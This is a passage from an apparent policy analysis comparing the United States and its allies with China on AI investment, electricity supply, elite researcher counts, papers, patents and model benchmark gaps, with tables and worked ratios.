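| Private investment in AI companies, 2013 to 2025 | 757 | 132 | 5.7 to 1 |
| The same, with guidance funds and American public contracts | 778 | 316 | 2.5 to 1 |
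| Data centre spending, 2026 | about 800 | 139 | 5.8 to 1 |
| Data centre spending, 2026, adjusted for prices | about 800 | 185 | 4.3 to 1 |

China's low construction costs let it put up more buildings, but they don't give it more computing power. Everlyn and colleagues expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2026 and put China's at over 24 gigawatts, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The American lead in AI compute, counted by where the compute is located, is between 7 to 1 and 11 to 1. The two ratios differ partly because the capacity figures include ordinary data centres, many of which are partly empty in China. The rest of the difference reflects China's difficulty in getting good chips, which a price adjustment cannot capture. If anything, the adjustment for chips should go the other way, since Chinese companies often have to buy slower ones.

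### Allied money

America's allies have plenty of capital, but little of it goes into AI at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Europe's listed companies are worth about €16 trillion ($18 trillion) and that Norway's government pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main state fund. They say Japan and Britain also have large pools of capital, and suggest that joint investment funds could direct such money into AI infrastructure.

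The $18 trillion is a poor guide to how much Europe could invest. It is the stock market value of existing businesses, and shareholders would have to sell their shares to someone else before they could spend it on data centres. A pension fund's assets are easier to move. Norway's fund holds roughly $2 trillion. If it put 5% of that into new data centres, the $100 billion would be more than three times what private investors put into AI companies in all the other allied countries in 2025, but only about an eighth of what Americans are spending on data centres in 2026.

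Some allied money already finances American AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in the big American technology companies. Buying existing shares gives a company no new money, but buying its bonds does, and these companies now borrow heavily. The Japanese investor SoftBank is a founding partner in Stargate, a venture that plans to spend $100 billion to $500 billion on data centres in the United States by 2029. Counting SoftBank's capital for Japan and Stargate's budget for the United States would count SoftBank's contribution twice.

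Allied investors have fewer projects to finance at home. France has announced €109 billion of investment commitments in AI, but these may take years to produce buildings, if they ever do. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI gigafactories in June 2025, but a year later nobody had started building one. Lack of savings therefore does not seem to be holding these countries back. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, slow projects earn much less than fast ones, so an investor in Frankfurt has good reason to prefer a project in Texas. Public money is also scarce, with about $3.7 billion in AI contracts across Europe between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion from Britain.

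The United States also faces limits other than money. Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered data centre capacity late, according to Fitzgerald.

China's largest public contribution to AI infrastructure may be its investment in the power grid, which nobody labels as AI. Everlyn and colleagues report that the country's grid companies plan to invest over 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030. That is about $150 billion a year, more than Rhodium Group's estimate for all Chinese AI infrastructure in 2026.

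### How much electricity each side generates

In 2023 the United States generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity and China about 9,500. In 2025 the figures were 4,520 and 10,578, according to data from the energy research group Ember that the Pew Research Center compiled. The table adds the other allies on the list.

| | Electricity generated in 2025 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| United States | 4,520 |
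| European Union | 2,792 |
| Japan | 1,030 |
| Canada | about 645 |
| South Korea | about 625 |
| United Kingdom | about 290 |
| Taiwan | about 290 |
| Australia | 287 |
| Norway | about 160 |
| New Zealand | about 45 |
| **Allied list** | **about 10,700** |
| **China** | **10,578** |

The table uses electricity consumption for Canada and South Korea, where it is close to generation. The figures for Britain, Taiwan, Norway and New Zealand are rounded estimates based on recent years.

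The group's lead of about 1% in electricity generation is too small to mean much and has probably gone already. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that electricity demand grew by 503 TWh in China in 2025, compared with 131 TWh in the United States and about 13 TWh each in the EU and Japan. If 2026 was similar to 2025, China now generates more than the whole group. Adding India's 2,082 TWh would put the group clearly ahead again.

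The allied total also depends more on imported fuel than China's does. Japan gets 67% of its electricity from fossil fuels and imports nearly all of its coal and gas. Taiwan shut its last reactor in 2025 and burned more gas instead. China gets 54% of its electricity from coal, most of which it mines itself.

### Why a data centre cannot count on the national total

Nearly all the electricity a country generates already has a buyer, so a new data centre needs power that nobody else is using, at a place where the grid can deliver it.

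China seems to have more electricity to spare. In 2025 its output from solar, wind, nuclear and other clean sources rose by 561 TWh, more than demand did, so its coal plants generated 71 TWh less than the year before. If those plants generated as much as they did in 2024, they would supply about 8 more gigawatts around the clock, enough for several of the largest AI data centres being planned anywhere.

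The United States has idle plants too, but they are harder to use. Its power stations have about 1,250 gigawatts of capacity, and 4,520 TWh a year is an average of 516 gigawatts, or 41% of that. Much of the rest is not really spare, because solar panels produce nothing at night and utilities keep some gas plants for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings. A data centre that agreed to cut its use in those hours could draw on idle plants for most of the year, which is why Phillips-Robins and colleagues want grid rules to allow for flexible customers.

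Getting a grid connection is often harder than finding a power station. Reported waits for new data centres reach ten years in the Netherlands and seven in Germany and northern Virginia. They are five to seven years in Britain and more than five in Kanto, the region around Tokyo. The average across the United States is one to three years.

These waits bear little relation to how much electricity a country generates, and more likely come from problems with power lines, transformers and permits. EU electricity demand was lower in 2025 than in 2019, and Japan's was no higher than in 2015. If generation were the main obstacle, connecting a data centre in either place should have become easier.

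Distance limits the use of electricity within countries as well as between them. American companies built an average of 2,000 miles of transmission lines a year from 2012 to 2016, but only 700 a year from 2017 to 2021. Surplus wind power on the Great Plains is therefore of limited use to a data centre in Virginia. China has a similar problem because its cheap power is largely in the west and most of its customers are in the east. Its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" policy encourages companies to build data centres inland, nearer the power.

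Some American developers avoid the grid by generating their own electricity. The Colossus data centre in Tennessee uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines, and Meta plans 400 megawatts of on-site generation in Ohio. This costs more than grid power in most places, and turbines are scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Most operators treat on-site turbines as a stopgap, but with them a country can power new chips faster than it could through grid connections alone.

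### How much electricity AI uses

Estimates of the electricity used by data centres of all kinds vary widely. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, reports that they used 788 TWh worldwide in 2025. The United States accounted for 40% of this, or about 315 TWh, which was 7% of American electricity demand. The International Energy Agency's estimate for the world, cited by Ember, is about 500 TWh. The Energy Institute's figure rose by 130 TWh in a year, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*, while the International Energy Agency's projections imply a rise of about 60 TWh.

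AI accounts for only part of this. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts. Each country's portion can be roughly estimated from its share of compute. Epoch AI puts the United States' share at 72%, which would give it about 21 gigawatts of AI capacity. Running at full power all year, that capacity would use 187 TWh, or about 4% of the electricity the country generates.

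China's 10% of the compute would need about 3 gigawatts if its chips were as efficient as everyone else's, or about 7 if they were all as inefficient as Huawei's CloudMatrix. China's AI data centres would then use 26 to 65 TWh a year, at most 0.6% of the country's electricity generation. Everlyn and colleagues put Chinese data centres of every kind at 24 gigawatts, which would use about 2% of generation even at full load.

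China's surplus of electricity lets its AI developers run inefficient chips that would be costly to power elsewhere, but it cannot replace chips they are unable to buy or make. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. American companies often have chips but lack the power to run them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's biggest problem was power, not a glut of computing capacity. Another 100 TWh a year, delivered to the right sites, would let American companies switch on more chips, while in China most of it would go to factories and homes.

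## AI researchers: where they come from and where they work

Many of the best AI researchers studied in one country and work in another, so each country's total depends on which career stage is counted. By country of first degree, China has more of these researchers than any group of other countries. By country of work, it has more than the United States but fewer than the United States and its allies combined.

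### How analysts count elite researchers

Nobody keeps a register of good AI researchers, so most studies use researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. In 2025 it received 21,575 papers and accepted 5,290, or 24.5% (NeurIPS, 2025). Analysts look up where each author took a first degree, did graduate work and works now, so one person can count for a different country at each stage.

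Kaiming He's career shows how a researcher's classification depends on the measure used. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post essay, he earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate in Hong Kong. He then joined Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, where he co-wrote a paper on very deep neural networks that Nature found to be the most cited of this century. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. He counts as Chinese by first degree and American by current employer. While at Microsoft, he counted as Chinese by location, but as American by his employer's headquarters, which some studies use instead of location.

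First degrees are only a rough guide to nationality. A Chinese teenager who goes to Berkeley counts as American by this method.

### From 2019 to 2025

The best-known series of studies of AI researchers began with MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Its first tracker sampled 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019 and traced their 675 authors. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) did the same for the 2022 conference. It treated accepted authors as roughly the top 20% of the field and a smaller group as the top 2%. The share of the larger group with first degrees from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, when 18% had first degrees from the United States, as OODA Loop noted. More researchers in both groups still worked in the United States than in any other country.

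In September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang updated the series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. The 2025 conference had 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang found full career histories for 10,280 of them. The histories came from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers and describe their own careers (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

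| Elite AI researchers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First degree, 2019 | 20% | 29% |
| First degree, 2022 | 18% | 47% |
| First degree, 2025 | 13% | 57% |
| Workplace, 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| Workplace, 2022 | 46% | 27% |
| Workplace, 2025 | 34% | 41% |

The three years are not perfectly comparable. For 2022 the table uses Ma and Yang's workplace shares, but an earlier Carnegie study gives 42% for the United States and 28% for China. Ma and Yang also traced only 40% of the 2025 authors, and those with complete profiles may differ from the rest. A separate analysis by The Economist put China's share of first degrees in 2025 at 51%, not 57%.

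A bigger weakness is that conference data omit researchers who do not publish. The leading American companies have become more secretive about their models, and Google, the top employer in 2022, has since fallen behind Peking University, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST. Some of the American decline may therefore reflect companies publishing less. But this seems unlikely to explain a fall from 59% to 34%, because American universities still publish as before.

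China's gain came about equally from two changes. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees rose from 46% to 57% in Ma and Yang's figures, and the share of those researchers who work in China rose from 57% to 69%, according to 凤凰网.

2022: 46% × 57% = 26% of all elite researchers

2025, if the same proportion had stayed: 57% × 57% = 32%

2025, with the actual proportion: 57% × 69% = 39%

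If the proportion staying had not risen, and most of the extra 7% had gone to the United States instead, more of these researchers would still work there than in any other country.

China also attracts few elite researchers from elsewhere. Researchers who took their first degrees in China and work there make up 39% of the total, and everyone working in China makes up 40.6%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. About 97% of the elite researchers working in China therefore took their first degrees there. The share was similar in 2019 and 2022.

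### The allied total under each rule

If 57% of elite researchers took their first degree in China, the rest of the world accounts for 43%. By this measure, the United States and its allies would trail China even if India's graduates were counted with theirs.

Counting by workplace gives the opposite result. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists the eight countries with the most authorships at the conference, counting each person once per paper. China had 12,046 and the United States 9,058. Adding South Korea, Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia brings the allied total to 13,344, which is 11% more than China's. The true lead is larger, because France, Japan, Taiwan and the smaller EU countries fall outside the top eight. China's figure probably includes Hong Kong, which would otherwise probably be listed separately in the top eight.

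The next table shows these figures alongside a much broader count from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index. It includes people who have produced AI papers, patents, datasets or models. The doctorate column is each country's total multiplied by the share of these people who hold a doctorate.

| | NeurIPS 2025 authorships | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Of these, with a doctorate |
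|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9,058 | 220,520 | 92,600 |
| Germany | 924 | 48,520 | 12,500 |
| United Kingdom | 1,044 | 34,370 | 17,600 |
| Canada | 743 | 31,450 | 11,500 |
| France | under 455 | 18,820 | 7,700 |
| Australia | 455 | 14,540 | 7,300 |
| Japan | under 455 | 6,280 | 2,200 |
| South Korea | 1,120 | 5,960 | 2,500 |
| Taiwan | under 455 | not covered | not covered |
| China | 12,046 | not covered | not covered |

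Allies add far more to the broad count than to the elite one. Including the other EU members that Stanford HAI lists, the allied total in the broad count is about 434,000, nearly twice the American figure. The allies in Paper Copilot's list add only 47% to the American total. But the broad count looks unreliable for parts of Asia. South Korea has more NeurIPS authorships than Germany but only an eighth as many authors and inventors in the broad count. Taiwan is missing from that count, though its engineers matter much more to chipmaking than to AI papers.

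The broad count leaves out China, so it can't show which country leads. Digital Science, a research data company, reports 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Its American figure is about a sixteenth of Stanford HAI's, so the two organizations clearly define researchers differently, and their figures shouldn't be combined. China also awarded more bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, about 1.7 million compared with about 500,000 in the United States. Most of those graduates will never work on AI, so the degree figures are a better guide to how many researchers China could train in future than to how many it has.

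Because the United States alone is now behind by workplace, its allies matter here in a way that they do not for compute. The break-even formula for the usable share gives

(12,046 − 9,058) ÷ 4,286 = 0.70

where 4,286 is the number of authorships from the five listed allies. The group would draw level with China only if it could use 70% of what those allies' researchers do, or somewhat less once the unlisted allies are included.

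### Chinese researchers in American laboratories

A large part of America's research strength comes from China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites the Paulson Institute's finding that 38% of top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Stan reports that this share has since risen by four percentage points, which would make it about 42%. Researchers with American first degrees make up only about 34%, an estimate based on the United States producing 13% of top researchers and keeping 89% of them.

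People who took their first degree in China and now work in America make up about 14% of the world's elite researchers. They count toward China's share when researchers are grouped by first degree and toward America's when grouped by workplace, so the leading country can depend on the measure. Without them, the American share by workplace would fall from 34% to 20%.

American dependence on Chinese researchers may be weaker inside the companies that build the most advanced models, though the evidence is mixed. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that seven of the first 11 researchers Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab were born in China, and that all 11 were immigrants. But The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, a count that misses people born in China who studied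 only abroad. Matt Sheehan, who worked on the first tracker, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research.

When a researcher moves between the United States and China, the gap between the two countries changes by two, because one loses a researcher and the other gains one. If a tenth of the Chinese-trained researchers in America went to China, China's lead by workplace would grow from about 6 percentage points to about 9. A move from Toronto to Boston raises the American total but not the combined total for the United States and its allies. The United States could therefore recruit heavily from Canada and Germany, which both lost more AI researchers than they gained in 2025, without improving the allied position.

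The number of job changes in the news is a poor guide to how many AI researchers work in each country, because only moves between countries change the national totals. In 2025 a Chinese researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google, another American company, partly because he objected to what Anthropic's executives had said about China. A different Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent.

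### Who stays, who returns and who never comes

Most Chinese researchers who have settled in America stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on the 675 authors in the first tracker. Of these, 100 had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Those years included visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a string of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed.

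An earlier study, CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*, similarly found that nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years. Over a longer period and across all the sciences, a quarter of graduates leave, according to *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025), which matched graduates of American doctoral programs to the addresses on their later papers for up to 15 years after graduation.

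The ten who returned to China were unusually influential. They include two founders (one is Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI), two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at leading universities. A head count does not measure this influence, because it counts Yang the same as a new doctoral student.

The Hoover Institution traced the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that most of those who had trained in the United States had gone back to China. This does not contradict the findings above, because the two studies sampled different groups. People who write papers for a Chinese company are likely to live in China, while anyone at an American institution in 2019 had already chosen America at least once. Neither study shows how likely a typical Chinese graduate student is to return. The DeepSeek study's more useful finding is that over half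 of the researchers had never had an affiliation outside China, so the company needed neither American training nor returnees for most of its staff.

America's larger problem is that fewer researchers come in the first place. In 2019, 37% of elite researchers with first degrees from China were at Chinese institutions. That share had risen 20 points by 2022 and another 12 by 2025. Most of the increase came before President Trump's second term, so visa policy can't be the whole explanation. In those earlier years, the pandemic closed borders and Chinese companies began to offer work at the forefront of the field.

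American visa policy has become harsher. The Trump administration has begun to revoke the visas of Chinese students with ties to their government, and it has proposed a fee of $103,265 for a new H-1B, the visa that American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. More still arrive than leave, but the net inflow in 2025 was less than a tenth of its 2022 peak. These data cover only talent outside China, so they probably miss many moves to and from China. The fall therefore suggests that America is also becoming less attractive to people from other countries.

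China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants over the past two years to recruit foreign AI researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). It has had little success so far. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, one researcher has moved from the United States to China. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of Chinese researchers coming home. China's gains come from its own people, and they can continue for as long as its universities produce so many researchers.

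Dan Wang argues in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that Chinese researchers go to American laboratories for the pay, the colleagues and access to much more compute. If he is right, the United States attracts researchers partly through its lead in chips, and would lose some of them if it lost that lead.

### When models do part of the research

All of these counts assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true in the leading American laboratories. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

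In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. The agents did 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code to serve models. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. A laboratory short of chips cannot give its researchers that much help.

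According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of these companies wrote in a July 2026 letter that frontier AI companies were close to fully automating their research. AI's success on tasks of a few hours does not show that they are close, because much of research consists of deciding over months which problems to work on.

If models do the research, a country's research labour depends partly on its chips. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and use more AI models to design them. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so doubling the compute does not double the speed. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and that, if their models are equally capable, this makes its research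 about 1.9 times as fast.

The estimate is close to a square-root rule:

research speed ratio = (compute ratio)^0.5, so 3.5^0.5 = 1.87

The exponent is the uncertain part. With an exponent of 0.4, the same advantage gives 1.65 times the speed; with 0.75, it gives 2.6 times. A higher exponent becomes more plausible as automation proceeds, because compute then runs the researchers as well as their experiments. However, Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that there may be a limit to how much research can be done in parallel. A laboratory at that limit would gain little from more agents until better methods raised it.

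Parrack uses the estimate to argue that America's lead is large enough for it to slow its most advanced research for safety. He puts the country's lead in compute at about 9 to 1, which is larger than one laboratory's lead over another because several American companies share the country's compute. If China spent half of its compute on research and America matched that amount, America would have 8.5 units left for other work and China 0.5, or 17 to 1. Parrack also warns that America could suddenly lose its research lead if China stole American models or trained its own on their outputs.

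Good researchers can make up for some missing compute by finding more efficient methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that this closes the gap only if the methods help a laboratory with few chips more than one with many. DeepSeek published several of its best ideas, so its American competitors could use them too.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the relative importance of people and chips:

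research output = researchers^a × compute^(1 − a)

Here a is the weight on people, between 0 and 1. Suppose China has 1.2 times as many researchers, as in the count of elite researchers by workplace, and the United States has 7 times the compute. With a at 0.5, American research output is 2.4 times China's. With Digital Science's head count, in which China has 3.6 times as many researchers, American output is only 1.4 times China's. If people matter much more than chips, with a at 0.8, the same head count makes China's output 1.9 times America's. The formula leaves out differences in skill. Nobody has measured a accurately, but the laboratories' reports suggest that it is falling.

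If *a* fell, the allies would also contribute less. The other allies account for at least 32% of the group's authorships at NeurIPS but probably host only about 12% of its compute. A researcher in Seoul or Paris without access to American chips would then add less to the group's research than a head count implies.

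## Papers, patents and models

Countries use their researchers, chips and money to produce papers, patents and AI models. China publishes more AI papers than any other country and receives about three-quarters of new AI patents. Its lead shrinks or disappears in counts of only the most influential work, and nearly all of the most capable models are American. America's allies publish many papers but produce very few leading models.

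### Counting a paper with authors in several countries

A group's total depends on how analysts count papers with authors in more than one country. Full counting credits each country with a whole paper, while fractional counting divides a single credit among them.

If a paper comes from one American, one British and one Chinese institution, full counting gives each country one paper, so adding the American and British figures counts the same paper twice. Fractional counting gives each country a third of a paper, so the United States and its allies together get two-thirds.

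The allies have twice China's credit here under either method. The distortion in full counting comes from papers that allies write with each other. If British and American researchers write ten papers together and Chinese researchers write ten on their own, full counting credits the allies with 20 papers and China with 10, while fractional counting credits each side with 10.

Stanford HAI uses full counting for the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, so a paper with authors in several places counts once for each, and the counts for the ten places it lists add up to 155. The United States has 46, Australia 14, Britain 9, Germany 8 and Canada 5. These add up to 82, but could represent as few as 46 different papers if every allied paper also had an American author. China has 41, or up to 56 with Hong Kong. The United States and its allies are probably ahead, but these counts are not enough to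 prove it.

The Critical Technology Tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) compares countries' research in 74 technologies, using fractional counting. Under ASPI's *Methodology*, each author of a five-author paper gets 20% of the credit, and an author with two institutions splits that 20% between them. Analysts can therefore add these shares without double counting. The tracker also provides totals for the EU, NATO and AUKUS (the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States), and users can build groups of up to five countries, according to ASPI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The allied list has 36 members, so analysts have to add up their individual shares to get a total.

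In the table, the first two rows use ASPI's data and the rest use Stanford HAI's.

| | United States | Allied list | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning papers, 2019 to 2023 | 14.8% | at least 41.8% | 32.0% |
| The same, top 10% by citations | 15.4% | at least 31.7% | 36.5% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 46 | 46 to 82 | 41 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | about 25% | 74.2% |
| Citations of AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024 | 51.9% | about 68% | 29.8% |
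| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | about 58 | 30 |

### From all papers to the most cited

The United States publishes far fewer AI papers than China, but together with its allies it publishes more. Stanford HAI's broader count supports this, though less clearly, because it doesn't identify a country for 39% of the 258,000 AI papers published in 2024. Of the rest, China has 29%, while the United States and Europe together have 30%, even without Japan, South Korea, Canada or Australia. The count covers only papers in English, so it misses what Chinese researchers publish in Chinese.

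China does better among highly cited papers, which ASPI defines as the top 10% of those published in a given year. The allied figure of 31.7% covers only the United States and the six allies in ASPI's top ten, so the remaining allies would have to add 4.8 percentage points to match China. Japan, France, Spain, Taiwan and five smaller EU countries produced 10.5% of all papers. They would close the gap even if their papers were a little under half as likely as the average paper to reach the top 10%. The United States and its allies therefore probably matched or narrowly beat China in those years.

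It may have fallen behind since. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article in The Strategist on the 2026 update, reports that machine learning now carries a "high" risk of a Chinese monopoly. That rating requires China to have at least eight of the world's top ten institutions and three times as much highly cited research as the runner-up. In the older data, China's share of that research was 36.5% and America's was 15.4%, a ratio of 2.4. For the ratio to reach 3, China's share would have to rise to 46% or America's fall to 12%, with the other unchanged.

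The Strategist (2025) reported that generative AI and computer vision already had the same rating. China has also overtaken the United States in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. China leads in 69 of the 74 technologies, and the EU, counted as a single bloc, leads in three.

The United States is still narrowly ahead of China in the most highly cited papers. Its H-index for machine learning was 248, meaning that 248 American papers had at least 248 citations each, and China's was 235. ASPI considers a lead too close to call when the H-index and the top-10% share put different countries first, as they do here. H-indices of different countries cannot be added, so this measure gives no allied total. The American lead in the 100 most-cited papers shrank between 2021 and 2024, as the US count fell from 64 to 46 and China's rose from 33 to 41.

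Citations are an imperfect measure of influence because researchers tend to cite people from their own country. *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a Nature news article republished by e-mc2.gr, reports that this favours large countries. The benefit should be greatest for countries whose research output is growing fast. Suppose each new paper cites six papers published by compatriots the year before. Last year's papers would then get an average of six domestic citations each if the country's output stayed constant, but 7.2 if it grew by 20%. Part of China's rise among highly cited papers may therefore come only from growth in the number of papers it publishes.

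Good papers do not guarantee good products either. China ranks first in research on advanced aircraft engines, but a researcher quoted in the Nature article cites engines as an example of how a country's publications can be more advanced than its engineering.

### Patents

The allied share of patents has to be estimated, because Stanford HAI gives totals only for the United States, Europe, India, China and the rest of the world. It also reports patents per head. South Korea's 14.3 per 100,000 people implies about 7,400 AI patents in 2024, and Japan's 4.3 implies about 5,300. Together they account for nearly all of the 13,700 patents in the rest-of-the-world total. Adding them to the American and European totals gives the United States and its allies about a quarter of the world's AI patents, a third of China's share.

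These numbers partly reflect official incentives. For years, Chinese local governments set patent targets and paid companies and universities for patents, which encouraged some to file for inventions they had no plans to use. In 2021 the national patent office ordered an end to these payments by 2025. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a report from the Japanese bank MUFG, finds that under 10% of Chinese patent applications are filed abroad. Foreign patents cost money, so a company usually seeks them only for inventions it expects to be valuable in other markets. But companies may patent many useful inventions only in China because the Chinese market is so big.

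The United States leads China by 52% to 30% when patent citations are counted, reversing the result. This measure probably overstates the American lead. American applicants have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier work they know about, so American patents tend to cite more, and most patent citations are domestic. The figures also go back to 2010, which gives older American patents more time to collect citations. The United States received 43% of the world's new AI patents in 2015. However, American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones much less, which raises China's share of citations.

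### Research that companies keep to themselves

Companies wrote only 11.5% of AI papers in 2024, but in 2025 they produced 87 of the 95 models that Epoch AI considers notable. They are also publishing less of their best work. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022, but only six of the top 100 from 2024. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the size of several of their largest systems or how much data they trained them on. This secrecy probably lowers the counts of American papers and researchers more than the Chinese counts.

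Counts of models avoid this problem, since a company has to release a model to make money from it. Epoch AI's list doesn't cover every model, because it chooses notable ones by hand, based on advances in performance, historical importance or many citations. OpenAI had 19 models on the list for 2025, Google 12 and China's Alibaba 11. U.S. allies had about eight in total. South Korea had five, four of them from LG, and Britain, France and Canada had one each.

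Britain has a larger role than its single model suggests. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI's data on model capabilities list Gemini under both Britain and the United States. By that count, Britain shares credit for some of the world's best models, though an American company owns them and decides how to use them.

### The gap between the best models

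In early December 2026, the best American model was well ahead of the best Chinese one. In the Chinese technology column *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, 祁 (2026) reports the latest scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that gives leading models a common set of tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 62. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47, which is 28% below the leader.

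The gap between American and Chinese models had looked much smaller in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) put that model within three points of Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. In September, it gave the two best American models 53 points each and China's GLM-5.3 Flash, the third-best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), 42.

Some of this change comes from the tests. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October to include real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. Kimi had ranked fourth on the previous version. Private questions are fairer because developers cannot prepare their models for them, and 祁 suspects that older tests did not show a real difference in ability. American companies also released better models during the autumn, so it is hard to say how much of the wider gap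 is new.

Other percentages are even less comparable. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the American lead at 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June and considered that a record low, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned China Daily reported about 3%.

The meaning of a percentage lead also depends on the scale. Earlier editions of Stanford's index used ratings from Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. On a scale like that, a model rated 1,500 is 2.7% ahead of one rated 1,461 and wins about 56% of the votes between them. Adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce the percentage lead but leave the share of votes the same.

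Many analysts therefore measure the gap in months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April, CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models in general, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

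In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a lag measured in months is ambiguous because companies release models only every few months. Suppose American models score 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in December. The Chinese model came out 11 months after the American model it beats and five months after the one it has yet to match. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 145 in April, which gives a lag of eight months.

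The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3 had beaten leading American models at designing web pages (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026), but a joint British and American test in July found it well below the best models at cyberattack tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Comparing only the best models also leaves out how many good developers each country has. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones.

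Chinese models also draw on inputs from outside China. A developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. 祁 recounts Anthropic's finding that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies have not confirmed all the details, and nobody outside them knows how much their models gained. If they gained a lot, American compute contributed to part of what China appeared to achieve with its own limited compute.

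Apart from Google DeepMind's work in London, the other allies have almost no presence at the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold nearly all of the top ten places in the December ranking. France's Mistral is among the best-known allied developers outside the United States. In May 2025 its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's capability index, against 146.8 for OpenAI's o3 and 139.4 for Alibaba's Qwen3. Epoch AI estimates that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, so Mistral was about ten months behind the United States and Alibaba about six.

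Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 both failed every task in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a 2026 test of tax work, and the best American model passed only 10.8%. The test is too hard to show which of the weaker models is better.

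## What allies add to American strength, and whether that changes who leads

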